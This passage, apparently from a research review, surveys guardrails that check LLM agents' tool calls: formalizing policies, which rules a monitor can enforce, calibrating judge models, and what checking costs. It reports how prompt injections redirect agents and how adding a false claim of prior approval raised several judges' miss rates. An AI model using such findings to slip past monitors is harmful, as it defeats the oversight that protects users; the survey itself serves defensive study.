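The main mistake was to require a covered reason for every cancellation, when the policy requires one only if the customer relies on insurance. The recorded runs could not reveal this because they contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A rule against all cancellations would have matched the judge's labels every time, just as a ban on writes would have scored perfectly in the Cedar test. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so the check could not catch a sentence that both misread in the same way.

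### Comparing one formula with another

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a round-trip method because a solver can compare two formulas exactly but cannot compare a formula with a sentence. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again without seeing the original. The solver, Z3, then searches for a situation in which the two formulas give different answers. If it proves that there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

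The method was tested on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 on hunting and fishing. These statutes have the same kinds of exceptions and thresholds as company policies. At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. When they differed, a model diagnosed which translation step had failed, and the system repaired that step and repeated the later ones. After up to three rounds of repair, 79% to 95% were equivalent.

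The best results came from using two different models. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors in its own translations poorly, usually attributing them to the first step (in 97% of its diagnoses on the wildlife rules). When Claude Opus 4.6 did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 still did the translations and repairs, equivalence rose from 83% to 91% on traffic rules and from 79% to 95% on wildlife rules.

Equivalent formulas can still misstate the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, much smaller model to compare each rule with its back-translation. It labelled the pair unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent and 29% of the rules whose formulas were not. Formulas that pass the solver's test are therefore less likely to be wrong, but the risk is still substantial. The smaller model also makes mistakes on legal text, so some of its labels may be wrong.

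The faulty cap rule shows how a round-trip check can miss an error. Translated into English, the rule becomes "block a transfer to anyone who has already received more than $500 today". A model would probably turn that sentence back into the same faulty formula, and Z3 would report that the two formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say an independent expert must review the output before any safety-critical use.

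### Stating what the policy must allow

A ban on all writes succeeds in tests that only count blocked actions. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, prevent this by fixing limits in both directions before a model writes the policy. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a set that the policy must stay within. If L is the set of requests in the floors, U the set within the ceilings, and P the set that the policy permits, the policy passes when

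L ⊆ P ⊆ U

For the payment cap, the floor and the ceiling would both be the transfers that keep the day's total at or below $500. A ban on transfers fails the floor because it blocks transfers the policy should allow. The faulty rule fails the ceiling because it allows transfers that exceed the cap, and Cedar's analysis tool can produce a counterexample, such as a $300 transfer to someone who has already received $250 that day. AutoCedar gives the model the counterexample and instructs it to tighten the policy, and the model tries again.

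The floors and ceilings come from the source text. A model proposes one small condition for each requirement, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and software combines the approved conditions. In one example, a policy for sharing an album lets band members download tracks and adds that "the producer may also download any track". This could mean that the producer has a separate right to download, or that only a band member who is the producer may do so. The reviewer has to choose a reading before the model writes the policy.

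The reviewer also approves the vocabulary. If the schema records that someone is "a band member" but not which band they belong to, a member of any band could download the album. According to Vatsa and colleagues, no later check can find that mistake.

AutoCedar was tested on 200 requirements for which a separate program had produced the correct policy. GPT-6-Luna had the correct schema in every case. Its policies permitted exactly the right requests in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote them directly and in 178 (89%) when it used AutoCedar. Of the other 22 AutoCedar runs, three did not finish and 19 produced policies that passed their own floors and ceilings but were wrong.

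The mistake was in the floors or ceilings in all 19 cases. In 17, a floor included requests that the correct policy denies, so AutoCedar certified a policy that granted too much access. The requirements were more explicit than real company documents, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, so real policies would probably lead to more errors.

Missing vocabulary was the larger problem for AutoCedar on three sets of requirements for real systems, including a medical records system. Its schema could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 requests but decided only 109 of those correctly. Some of the inexpressible requests came from sentences about workflow rather than access.

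### Policies written once and policies revised with people

In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of writing task-specific policies, enforcing both the same way. Their agents run on diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it over many steps. At each step, their system, CoDA, suppresses tool names and arguments that the policy forbids.

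Three commercial models each wrote one policy per AgentDojo task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, with no revision. The other policies also began as model drafts but went through several rounds of revision with human verification. An automated attacker then had up to 100 attempts per scenario to find wording that would redirect the agent.

No attack succeeded against the revised policies in any of the four AgentDojo environments. When a model wrote the policies in a single pass, without revision, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the scenarios in the other three environments. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the banking failures came from the policies.

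It is unclear how much of the difference is due to people. Cardei and colleagues used test results during development to refine the revised policies, and they describe these policies as an upper bound on policy quality. A model that could revise its own policies after seeing the same results might have reduced the difference somewhat.

A policy language can also be too restricted to express a needed limit, so no reviewer can add it. For a request to refund a named account "for what they've sent me", Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that lets the agent look up transactions and send money only to that account. The policy does not limit the amount, because CoDA's banking rules cannot refer to a value that the agent has yet to look up. Sapien's policies can refer to such values, though they are sometimes imprecise for other reasons.

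### Leaving out human review

The evidence supports keeping people involved when a mistake could cause serious harm. Even with AutoCedar's checks and unusually clear requirements, about one in ten completed policies was wrong, and most of the wrong ones granted too much access. A bank could not accept that error rate for a payment policy. More automated checking would help less than the individual results suggest if the same kind of model writes the rule, translates it back and judges the outcome, because it may make the same misreading at each step.

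It is less clear how much a reviewer would help. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, and the comparison by Cardei and colleagues does not separate the effect of human judgement from that of repeated testing. People also miss mistakes, such as the one in Soteria's compensation rule, and some of LeanGuard's hand-corrected rules are stricter than the policy they came from.

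Reviewers probably catch more errors by checking how a rule treats particular cases than by reading finished code. For the payment cap, two cases would expose both mistakes described here. If Dana has already received $250, the rule should allow another $250 but block $251. A ban on transfers would block the $250 payment, and the faulty rule would allow the $251 one. Testing a cancellation by a business-class customer with no covered reason, which the policy permits, would have exposed the main error in the translated airline policies.

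Nobody has time to test such cases on a policy written for a single task, and Palumbo and colleagues call the verified generation of these policies an open problem. This is another reason to keep generated policies within limits that people have reviewed, as Trident does with its root policy.

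## What a check before each action can guarantee

A guardrail cannot enforce every constraint, even one that matches the policy perfectly. It can keep the day's transfers to Dana under $500, but it cannot ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. Computer scientists explained this limit for ordinary programs years before language-model agents existed. Their results assume that the check always has correct information, so they show that the payment cap can be enforced but leave open whether the rule about personal data can be.

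### Safety properties and bad prefixes

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix, an opening stretch after which every possible continuation also violates the policy. If the assistant sends Dana $250 and then $300 on the same day, nothing it does afterwards can undo the breach of the cap.

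The limit exists because a monitor can check only the steps taken so far. It has to reject a run at a particular step, and the rejection is a mistake if a later step could still have made the run compliant.

| Rule | Where the bad prefix ends | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $500 a day to one recipient | At the transfer that takes the total past $500 | Yes |
| No messages after the user revokes access | At the first message after revocation | Yes |
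| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | Nowhere, because the confirmation could still come | No |
| Every complaint gets a reply within 24 hours | When 24 hours pass without a reply | No, because a monitor cannot stop the clock |
| The assistant's messages reveal nothing about a secret file | Nowhere, because the rule compares different runs | No |

In Schneider's version of the payment rule, a seller who has taken a payment must deliver. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but the seller can still do nothing. A monitor also can't enforce a real-time deadline, because time passes even when the program is halted. It could enforce a deadline counted in program steps, because it can halt the steps.

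Suppose an assistant reads a secret salary file, then schedules a meeting for Monday if the salary is above $100,000 and for Tuesday otherwise. Either invitation looks harmless. The leak appears only when someone compares the two runs, so a monitor that watches one run at a time can't detect it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this limit to agents, whose guardrails work the same way. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as no invitations after the agent opens a salary file, but it would also block harmless invitations. Trident's bound on an attacker's influence covers many runs at once, but only because Trident limits what its planner can learn.

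Schneider's result also does not cover software that analyses a program before it runs, because that software has information about steps that have not happened yet. Soteria's plan proofs use this information to show that a required later call appears on every path.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave monitors the power to withhold actions and insert them later. They required monitors to be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect always comply with the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves any run that already complies. Transparency is needed because a monitor could otherwise meet the requirements by blocking everything.

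A monitor of this kind can report to the program that an action went through while holding the action in a buffer. For the payment rule, it could hold each payment until the program issues the confirmation, and then release both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the monitor does not release the payment.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that buffering works for policies they call renewal properties. Roughly, an endless run complies with such a policy exactly when it keeps returning to a point at which everything so far complies. "Close every file you open" is not a renewal property. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2 and so on forever. This run complies because it eventually closes every file, but at least one file is always open, so the monitor could never release its buffer.

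Buffering also fails when the program needs a real result. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot withhold an email and also observe how the program handles the reply. Agents face this problem constantly because they choose most of their steps based on the result of the previous one.

### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Researchers call a monitor that restricts the program's actions a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions, while one placed after the learner replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both places, the shield interferes only when an action could endanger safety.

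A shield has to look ahead, as ProbGuard does. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the car can reduce its speed by one square per step. From a speed of four, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more squares before stopping, so the shield must start braking at least six squares from the edge.

To find such points in general, software treats the situation as a game between the controller and its environment. It computes every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the controller within those states. This requires a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must include everything the environment might do. Engineers can often write such a model for a vehicle or a robot, but writing one for the open web or a customer's replies is much harder.

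With a good enough model, shields can enforce more than safety properties. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shields to a class of goals that includes rules requiring an event to happen eventually. Because a shield can override the controller, it can steer towards the required event instead of waiting for the controller to produce it.

### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray adapts the classical results to a gate that decides on each tool call before it takes effect. The gate receives the history of executed calls, the proposed call, and the correct truth values of a fixed list of predicates. It must be sound and strictly transparent, meaning that if the agent's proposals comply, each one must go through unchanged when the agent makes it, so the gate cannot hold a payment back and release it later.

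Ray proves that a gate that checks each action before it runs can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the permitted histories, those with no bad prefix. The theorem covers every policy except the one that forbids every possible run.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recogniser alongside the agent and blocks a call exactly when it would give the history a bad prefix. Since every violation of a safety property contains a bad prefix, no violation can take effect. A compliant run contains no bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

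For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some violating run has no bad prefix, so every finite part of it could still continue into a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the calls of this violating run one at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in a compliant run with the same beginning, so transparency requires it to allow the call. It therefore allows the entire violating run, which contradicts soundness, so the policy must be a safety property. The gate must also be able to recognise the permitted histories, because they are exactly the histories in which it would allow every call.

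The payment rule shows the contradiction in a single step. Suppose the agent pays and then confirms in one run, but pays and never confirms in another. The two runs are identical when the agent proposes the payment. Allowing it lets the second run break the rule, while blocking it in the first run blocks a payment that would have been confirmed. Ray shows that neither choosing at random nor substituting a different call solves this problem. For the same reason, Agent-C and Soteria's monitor can detect a missing later call only when the task ends.

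A company can replace the rule with one that a gate can enforce. It could require confirmation before payment, or forbid a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first. Both are safety properties, although neither is quite equivalent to the original rule.

The daily cap meets Ray's conditions directly, because the running totals are all the gate needs to recognise a permitted history.

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking a call never makes things worse. This is true of blocking a transfer under the cap, but not of blocking the household robot in ProbGuard's example. If the gate stops the robot from turning off the stove, the stove stays on and becomes a hazard. Such cases need a shield that predicts what could happen after an action is allowed or blocked.

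The gate also needs records that show what each action does. In *Tether* (2026), one policy forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive file and has not rewritten since. The policy can track this when the agent copies and writes files through separate tools. With a general shell tool, each event is only a string of command text, so the policy can only approximate the rule. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a limit on approving whole programs in advance: a rulebook of n bits cannot certify every compliant plan of n bits.

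### Which policies software can analyse in advance

An operator may also want to know, before deployment, whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a set that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and lets rules test whether each counter is zero.

Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Someone could therefore write a policy that runs a program one step at a time and treats its halting as a violation. The policy can block something only if the program halts, which no general method can decide for every program. A gate could still enforce this policy, because it only has to compute the next step.

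The question becomes decidable under tighter restrictions. Counters may only go up, each test may compare only one counter with a fixed number, and each recipient has separate counters. A $500 cap in whole dollars then has only 502 cases, one for each total from $0 to $500 and one for any total over the cap. Recipients do not affect one another, so analysing one covers them all. The problem is then in PSPACE, so a program can solve it with a manageable amount of memory, although it may take a very long time.

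These restrictions still allow login requirements, spending caps, rate limits and revocation. They exclude a cap on net transfers, where a refund lowers the total, and any rule that compares two recipients' totals. Software may still be able to analyse a particular excluded rule, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### The best trade between misses and false blocks

The exact results, like LeanGuard's soundness theorem, do not cover a judge's estimate of whether an email contains personal data. Suppose a judge rates emails as follows, with invented figures:

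| Rating | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70% | 5% |
| Medium risk | 25% | 15% |
| Low risk | 5% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only high-risk emails misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant emails. Blocking medium-risk emails as well cuts misses to 5% but raises false blocks to 20%. Blocking a random half of the medium-risk emails gives 17.5% misses and 12.5% false blocks, midway between the two. All three points lie on this judge's ROC curve, which shows its best possible trade-offs between misses and false blocks.

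No rule that uses only the rating can do better than this curve. A high rating is 14 times as common among violating emails as among compliant ones, a medium rating less than twice as common, and a low rating one-sixteenth as common. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, blocking in that order catches the most violations at any given rate of false blocks. A wrapper that receives only the rating cannot distinguish between two medium-risk emails, however complex its logic.

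New information can improve the curve, but only if the judge uses it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo. The two calls in each pair had identical text, but the instruction for one came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give it. A judge that saw only the call would do no better than chance. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter version did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, gave both calls the same score in every pair.

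### What a conformal certificate promises

Operators rarely know a judge's true error rates. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses. The operator collects n violating calls, sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest and chooses a target miss rate δ. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold.

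With 99 violating calls and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violating call gets through only if it scores below that, which would place it among the lowest five of all 100 calls. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of getting through is 5%. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order in which the calls arrive carries no information.

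The certificate does not limit false blocks. With 18 violating calls and the same 5% target, (n + 1)δ is 0.95 and k is 0, so no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block every call. This meets the target because no violation gets through, but the agent can do no work. To avoid this, a 5% target needs at least 19 violating calls, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

Longer runs need more calibration data. To keep the risk of any miss over 30 steps below 5%, an operator can divide the 5% by 30, but this limits the risk at each step to 1 in 600, and calibration then needs at least 599 violating calls. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division but requires entire future runs to resemble the calibration runs, which is harder to ensure.

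The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a worse threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a different guarantee to choose prompts for guard models, limiting the chance that the chosen prompt exceeds the permitted risk.

Ray's test of 23 judges shows how easily a certificate becomes useless. The judges scored 97 user requests from AgentDojo, which counted as compliant, and 35 attack goals, which counted as violations. Ray repeatedly used half of the items for calibration and the other half for testing. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge had to block everything, because half of 35 violations is too few to calibrate a less strict threshold. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests.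 With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but with so few examples the true rate could be as high as 26%.

More examples would help, but the judges were also mediocre. The chance that a judge scored a random violation above a random compliant request ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better. The judges saw only short instructions without any history, so judges that read a full trajectory might do better or worse.

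A certificate that limits only the average violation rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, note that untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient. Fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the fields in their data. If every violation fell in those fields, a 1% limit on the average rate would allow about 8% of them to be violations. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a method with a 10% average limit kept the overall rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

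Their solution is a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit, it held violations in destination fields to 0.3% or less for all six models they tested. But the utility score, which measures how much legitimate work got through, was only 9.4–14.9%, even though the detector in this test could use the attacker's own text. Fields for passwords and other credentials were so rare that the data could not support a 1% limit for them.

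Some certificates limit the share of errors among the outputs that get through, instead of the share of errors missed. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum cost of this kind. If a model is wrong a fraction μ of the time and the limit is α, it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs. An error rate of 24% and a limit of 10% give 0.14 / 0.9, or about 16%. That minimum assumes that the system withholds only wrong outputs. If the score carries no information about which outputs are wrong, the only valid choice is to withhold them all.

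In Kotte's tests, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases when thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another. The tests covered tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text, not tool calls.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a judge misses 1% of violations, and an agent makes 50 violating attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

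1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

False blocks add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly blocks 5% of compliant calls and a compliant run has 30 steps, then under the same assumption the share of such runs with at least one interruption is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

To interrupt only 5% of these runs, the judge would need a false-block rate of about 0.17% per call, or one in 585.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all 50 attempts depend on the same blind spot in the check, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one miss stays at 1%. If two misses never occur in the same run, that chance rises to 50%. An attacker who learns from each block may exceed 50%, because later attempts can have more than a 1% chance of success.

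An attacker may also change what the judge reads. Let δ be the certified risk for a whole run of H steps, and η the most that such changes can add to the miss rate at any step. Ray's bound on the risk of an unsafe run becomes

min(1, δ + Hη)

If η is 0.2, the bound reaches 1 within five steps, so it no longer provides any guarantee. An operator who knew η could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, if η were smaller than the risk allowed per step. But Ray lists verifying a limit on η for reworded text as an open problem.

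Ray tested one such change by adding the same short claim of prior approval to all 35 attack goals. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B missed 23% of the original goals and 80% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer after the change, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. Some judges therefore seem to resist this wording, but the test doesn't show how they would do against an attacker who tries many wordings.

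### Why recorded runs may not predict live ones

An agent reacts when the gate blocks a call, so the gate's decisions affect which calls the agent makes next. A recording made without the gate cannot contain these reactions.

Ray proves that this can make it impossible to work out live performance from recordings. Suppose two agents each make a first call that is a violation half the time. If the gate allows that call, the second call is always harmless. The judge gives every call the same score, so a gate that must prevent all violations has to block the first call. After a block, agent A always makes a harmless second call, which the gate can allow. Agent B's second call is again a violation half the time, so the gate has to block that one too. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both agents, but the gate blocks an average of 0.5 compliant calls per run with A and 1.0 with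 B.

A gate can block fewer compliant actions if it is designed around how the agent reacts to a block. Ray constructed a case in which the agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same risk score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first one looked risky and 2% of the time if it did not. With a 5% limit on unsafe runs, the best gate that uses the first score when judging the second proposal blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that applies the same score threshold at both steps. These figures come from an exact calculation on a made-up agent, and nobody has a comparable model of how a real agent reacts.

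Recordings are more reliable for testing a guard that ends the run. *SafeMCP* (2026) points out that such a guard only cuts the trajectory short, so it makes the same decisions on a recording as it would live. That reasoning does not apply to a guard that lets the agent continue, such as TS-Flow.

Ray also put two judges in front of a live agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on all 949 AgentDojo attack pairs.

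| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

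Gemma-2-9B scored reasonably well on the recorded instructions but stopped few attacks as a live gate. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9, out of 144. A good score on static text is therefore not enough to make a gate effective. Ray used much higher thresholds for Gemma than for the small Qwen judge, so comparing their results does not show which is the better judge.

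Ray reran 389 pairs from the banking, Slack and travel tasks with and without each gate to look for attacks that the gate itself might cause. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. *AgentGuard* (2026) calls abnormal behaviour that appears only with a guardrail a "safety loss". *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks before tool calls can also raise task success by preventing changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

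Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may reflect ordinary variation between runs, although Ray takes them as proof that blocking redirected the agent. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 pairs in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun, so outcomes varied even without blocking. Running each pair several times under each condition would show how many of the 5 and the 22 successes the gates caused.

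## What checking costs and what happens after a blocked action

A guardrail adds four kinds of work to a task. A person or a model has to write the constraint, the guardrail has to ground its predicates, a checker has to evaluate it, and after a refusal the agent has to work out what to do instead. For the $500 cap on transfers to Dana, someone writes the rule once, the guardrail looks up the running total in a database, and the checker does one addition and one comparison. If the guardrail refuses the transfer, the agent has to query its language model again, which takes seconds. Evaluation usually takes the least time of the four, so a guardrail with fast checks can still slow a task down a lot.

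### Sapien's costs, one by one

Tiffany and colleagues timed each of these costs for Sapien, which writes a policy for each task and enforces it with a fixed program.

| Cost | When it arises | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Once per task | 43–100 s | 148 s |
| Grounding a predicate with a model | When code can't decide it | 1.4–3.5 s per task | About one such question per task |
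| Evaluating the policy | At every call | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Querying the agent's model again | After every refusal | 4.4–8.5 s | 7.2–10.7 s |

The ranges cover four models, and the 148 seconds is for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grounding adds little overhead when the evidence is already in a saved result, such as an invoice list, because ordinary code can look it up. The software that intercepts and logs each Toolathlon call took 15–45 milliseconds, at least 15 times as long as the check itself.

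With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the simple list of permitted tools, and 548 with no policy. Sapien added 131 seconds compared with no policy. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, so the rest of the task, including checks and retries, took about 17 seconds less than an unguarded run. Response times from a commercial model service vary by more than that, so the difference alone is weak evidence that the agent worked faster. But on tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it also needed about 20% fewer model queries with Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues attribute this to the agent being able to read the policy, which sets out the order of the steps.

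On AgentDojo, Sapien raised the average task time from 12–62 seconds, depending on the model, to 66–144 seconds. Writing the policy took 65–69% of the total time with Sapien, compared with 21% on Toolathlon. AgentDojo policies were quicker to write, but the tasks were shorter by a much larger factor, with most finishing within three or four model queries.

Some tasks take longer because part of the policy has to wait for a web page or an email. Filling in that part took another 74–196 seconds. The tool list took only 18–28 seconds to write, since it has no predicates and the model drafts it in one pass. Tiffany and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reusing policy templates for similar requests and letting the agent start as soon as the first stage of its policy is ready.

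### When a model has to judge

Grounding becomes the main running cost when a language model has to interpret the policy or the record. Chen and colleagues measured this cost for ShieldAgent in 2025, using GPT-4o as the main model. Each sample was a recorded trajectory, and the figures below are averages across the two kinds of attack they tested.

| Guard | GPT-4o queries per sample | Seconds per sample |
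|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 1 | 6.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| GuardAgent | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| Checking every rule in turn | 29.3 | 77.7 |

Chen and colleagues advertise savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time without naming the guard they are comparing with. The arithmetic matches the rule-by-rule check, the slowest of the four:

1 − 10.35 / 29.3 ≈ 64.7%

1 − 32.45 / 77.7 ≈ 58.2%

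ShieldAgent uses 27% fewer queries and takes 46% less time than GuardAgent. To achieve its higher accuracy, it needs ten times as many queries and five times as much time as the single prompt. The query count excludes the two small fine-tuned models that carry out ShieldAgent's searches and yes-or-no checks, and neither column includes the work of extracting rules from the policy documents. Newer models have different speeds and prices, so the ratios are more useful today than the times in seconds.

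A guard that does not generate text can be far faster. Lin and colleagues measured the average time per call for several guards on four test suites. DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds, AgentDoG 1.5 about 1.1 seconds, and GuardAgent about 6.3 seconds. SafePred, which uses a language model to predict the consequences of an action, took about 10.6 seconds. DreamGuard's language model only encodes text, so it does not generate an analysis word by word.

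GuardAgent takes about a minute for a whole trajectory in one study and six seconds for a single call in the other, so the results need not conflict.

### The cost of fixed programs

Kamath and colleagues measured complete retail and airline tasks, including the time the agent's own model needed. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B.

| Guard | Seconds per ordinary task | Seconds per adversarial task | Peak GPU memory, ordinary tasks |
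|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 28 | 67.7 GB |
| AgentSpec | 409 | 25 | 67.7 GB |
| Agent-C | 480 | 50 | 69.7 GB |
| DynaGuard | 494 | 44 | 81.4 GB |

Agent-C added 147 seconds to an ordinary task, or 44%, and AgentSpec added 76 seconds, or 23%. Kamath and colleagues did not time the solver separately, so it is unclear how much of Agent-C's increase came from checking formulas and how much from generating new calls after a rejection. With either system, the agent also completed more tasks within the rules than it did unguarded, and finishing a task may take longer than failing early. Agent-C's overhead was only 14 seconds lower than DynaGuard's, though Kamath and colleagues call it significantly lower. The two differ more clearly in memory use, because DynaGuard has to run a second language model.

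The way Agent-C replaces a rejected call has a large effect on how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it uses. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare going back to the point of the error, which only open-weight models allow, with prompting again. They counted the tokens used each time the agent called the model.

| Tasks | Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Written tokens discarded |
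|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Going back | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Prompting again | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Going back | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Prompting again | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

When Agent-C had to prompt the model again on airline tasks, it discarded more than half of the model's output. Commercial providers charge by the token, so their customers would pay for the discarded text. But this figure comes from a small model, and a stronger one might propose fewer calls that need replacing.

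### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which uses a fixed program to check an agent's actions. A signed credential identifies the agent and lists what it may do, such as fetch web pages or charge payments, along with limits on domains and amounts. The program intercepts each tool call and compares it with the policy. If a call exceeds a payment limit, the program refuses it and returns a code for "limit exceeded" with an explanation the agent can pass on to the user.

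*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a related system, reports that the Passport has a median decision time of 53 milliseconds, keeps its policy in a cloud registry, and fails closed. The trip to the registry may account for much of that time, since Sapien compares a call with a policy in less than one millisecond. The Passport is not designed to stop attacks that work through the content of a permitted message. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest with a $5,000 prize in which all 879 attempts at one level failed.

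*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 12.4 milliseconds for another fixed-program check, which compares proposed changes to cloud infrastructure with the true state of the system. The Passport's check takes about four times as long, but the two figures don't show which is more efficient because they come from different software doing different work.

| Reported figure | What it covers |
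|---|---|
| Sapien, under 1 ms | One comparison of a call with the policy |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops, 12.4 ms | The delay added to one proposed infrastructure change |
| DreamGuard, 25 ms | One complete call to the guard |
| Open Agent Passport, 53 ms | One decision, with the policy in a cloud registry |
| ShieldAgent, 32.5 s | Judging one recorded trajectory |
| Agent-C, 480 s | A whole task, including the agent's own work |

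Guards can be ranked by speed only within a single test, such as the one by Lin and colleagues or the one by Kamath and colleagues. Across tests, the table shows roughly that fixed programs and small trained networks decide in milliseconds, while guards that write out their reasoning take seconds.

### Retrying after a refusal

On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked an average of 2.16 calls per task, and the agent recovered from 84% of the blocks within one retry. Sapien helps the agent recover by reporting which argument failed and showing the code of the condition. Blocks were much rarer on AgentDojo, at 0.14 per task, but across the four models, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of the 54 blocks. Of the 20 AgentDojo runs with a block, 11 failed.

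The difference comes mainly from what Sapien blocked. On AgentDojo, most blocks stopped the change the user had asked for, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment. If the policy wrongly rejects the only correct amount, rewording the call won't get it approved, and the agent either repeats the call or gives up. These runs contained no attacks, so a block usually meant that either the agent's action or the policy was wrong.

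Sankar and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps by comparing the two versions of LeanGuard on τ²-bench. One version only refuses the action, while the other also names the failed rule and gives a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. They counted a blocked action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action.

| Result | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
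|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The increase in the recovery rate is statistically significant. Explanations also made the agent less likely to repeat a refused call. Its next attempt at the action was the same call, and was refused again, in 30% of cases without an explanation and 22% with one. The smallest model repeated refused calls just as often with an explanation as without one.

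With or without explanations, about three-quarters of the recovered actions were in tasks that the agent went on to solve. The agent solved only about 35% of the tasks in which it met a refusal and recovered no actions. Recovery may not fully explain that gap, because an agent that can fix a call is also more likely to do the rest of the task well.

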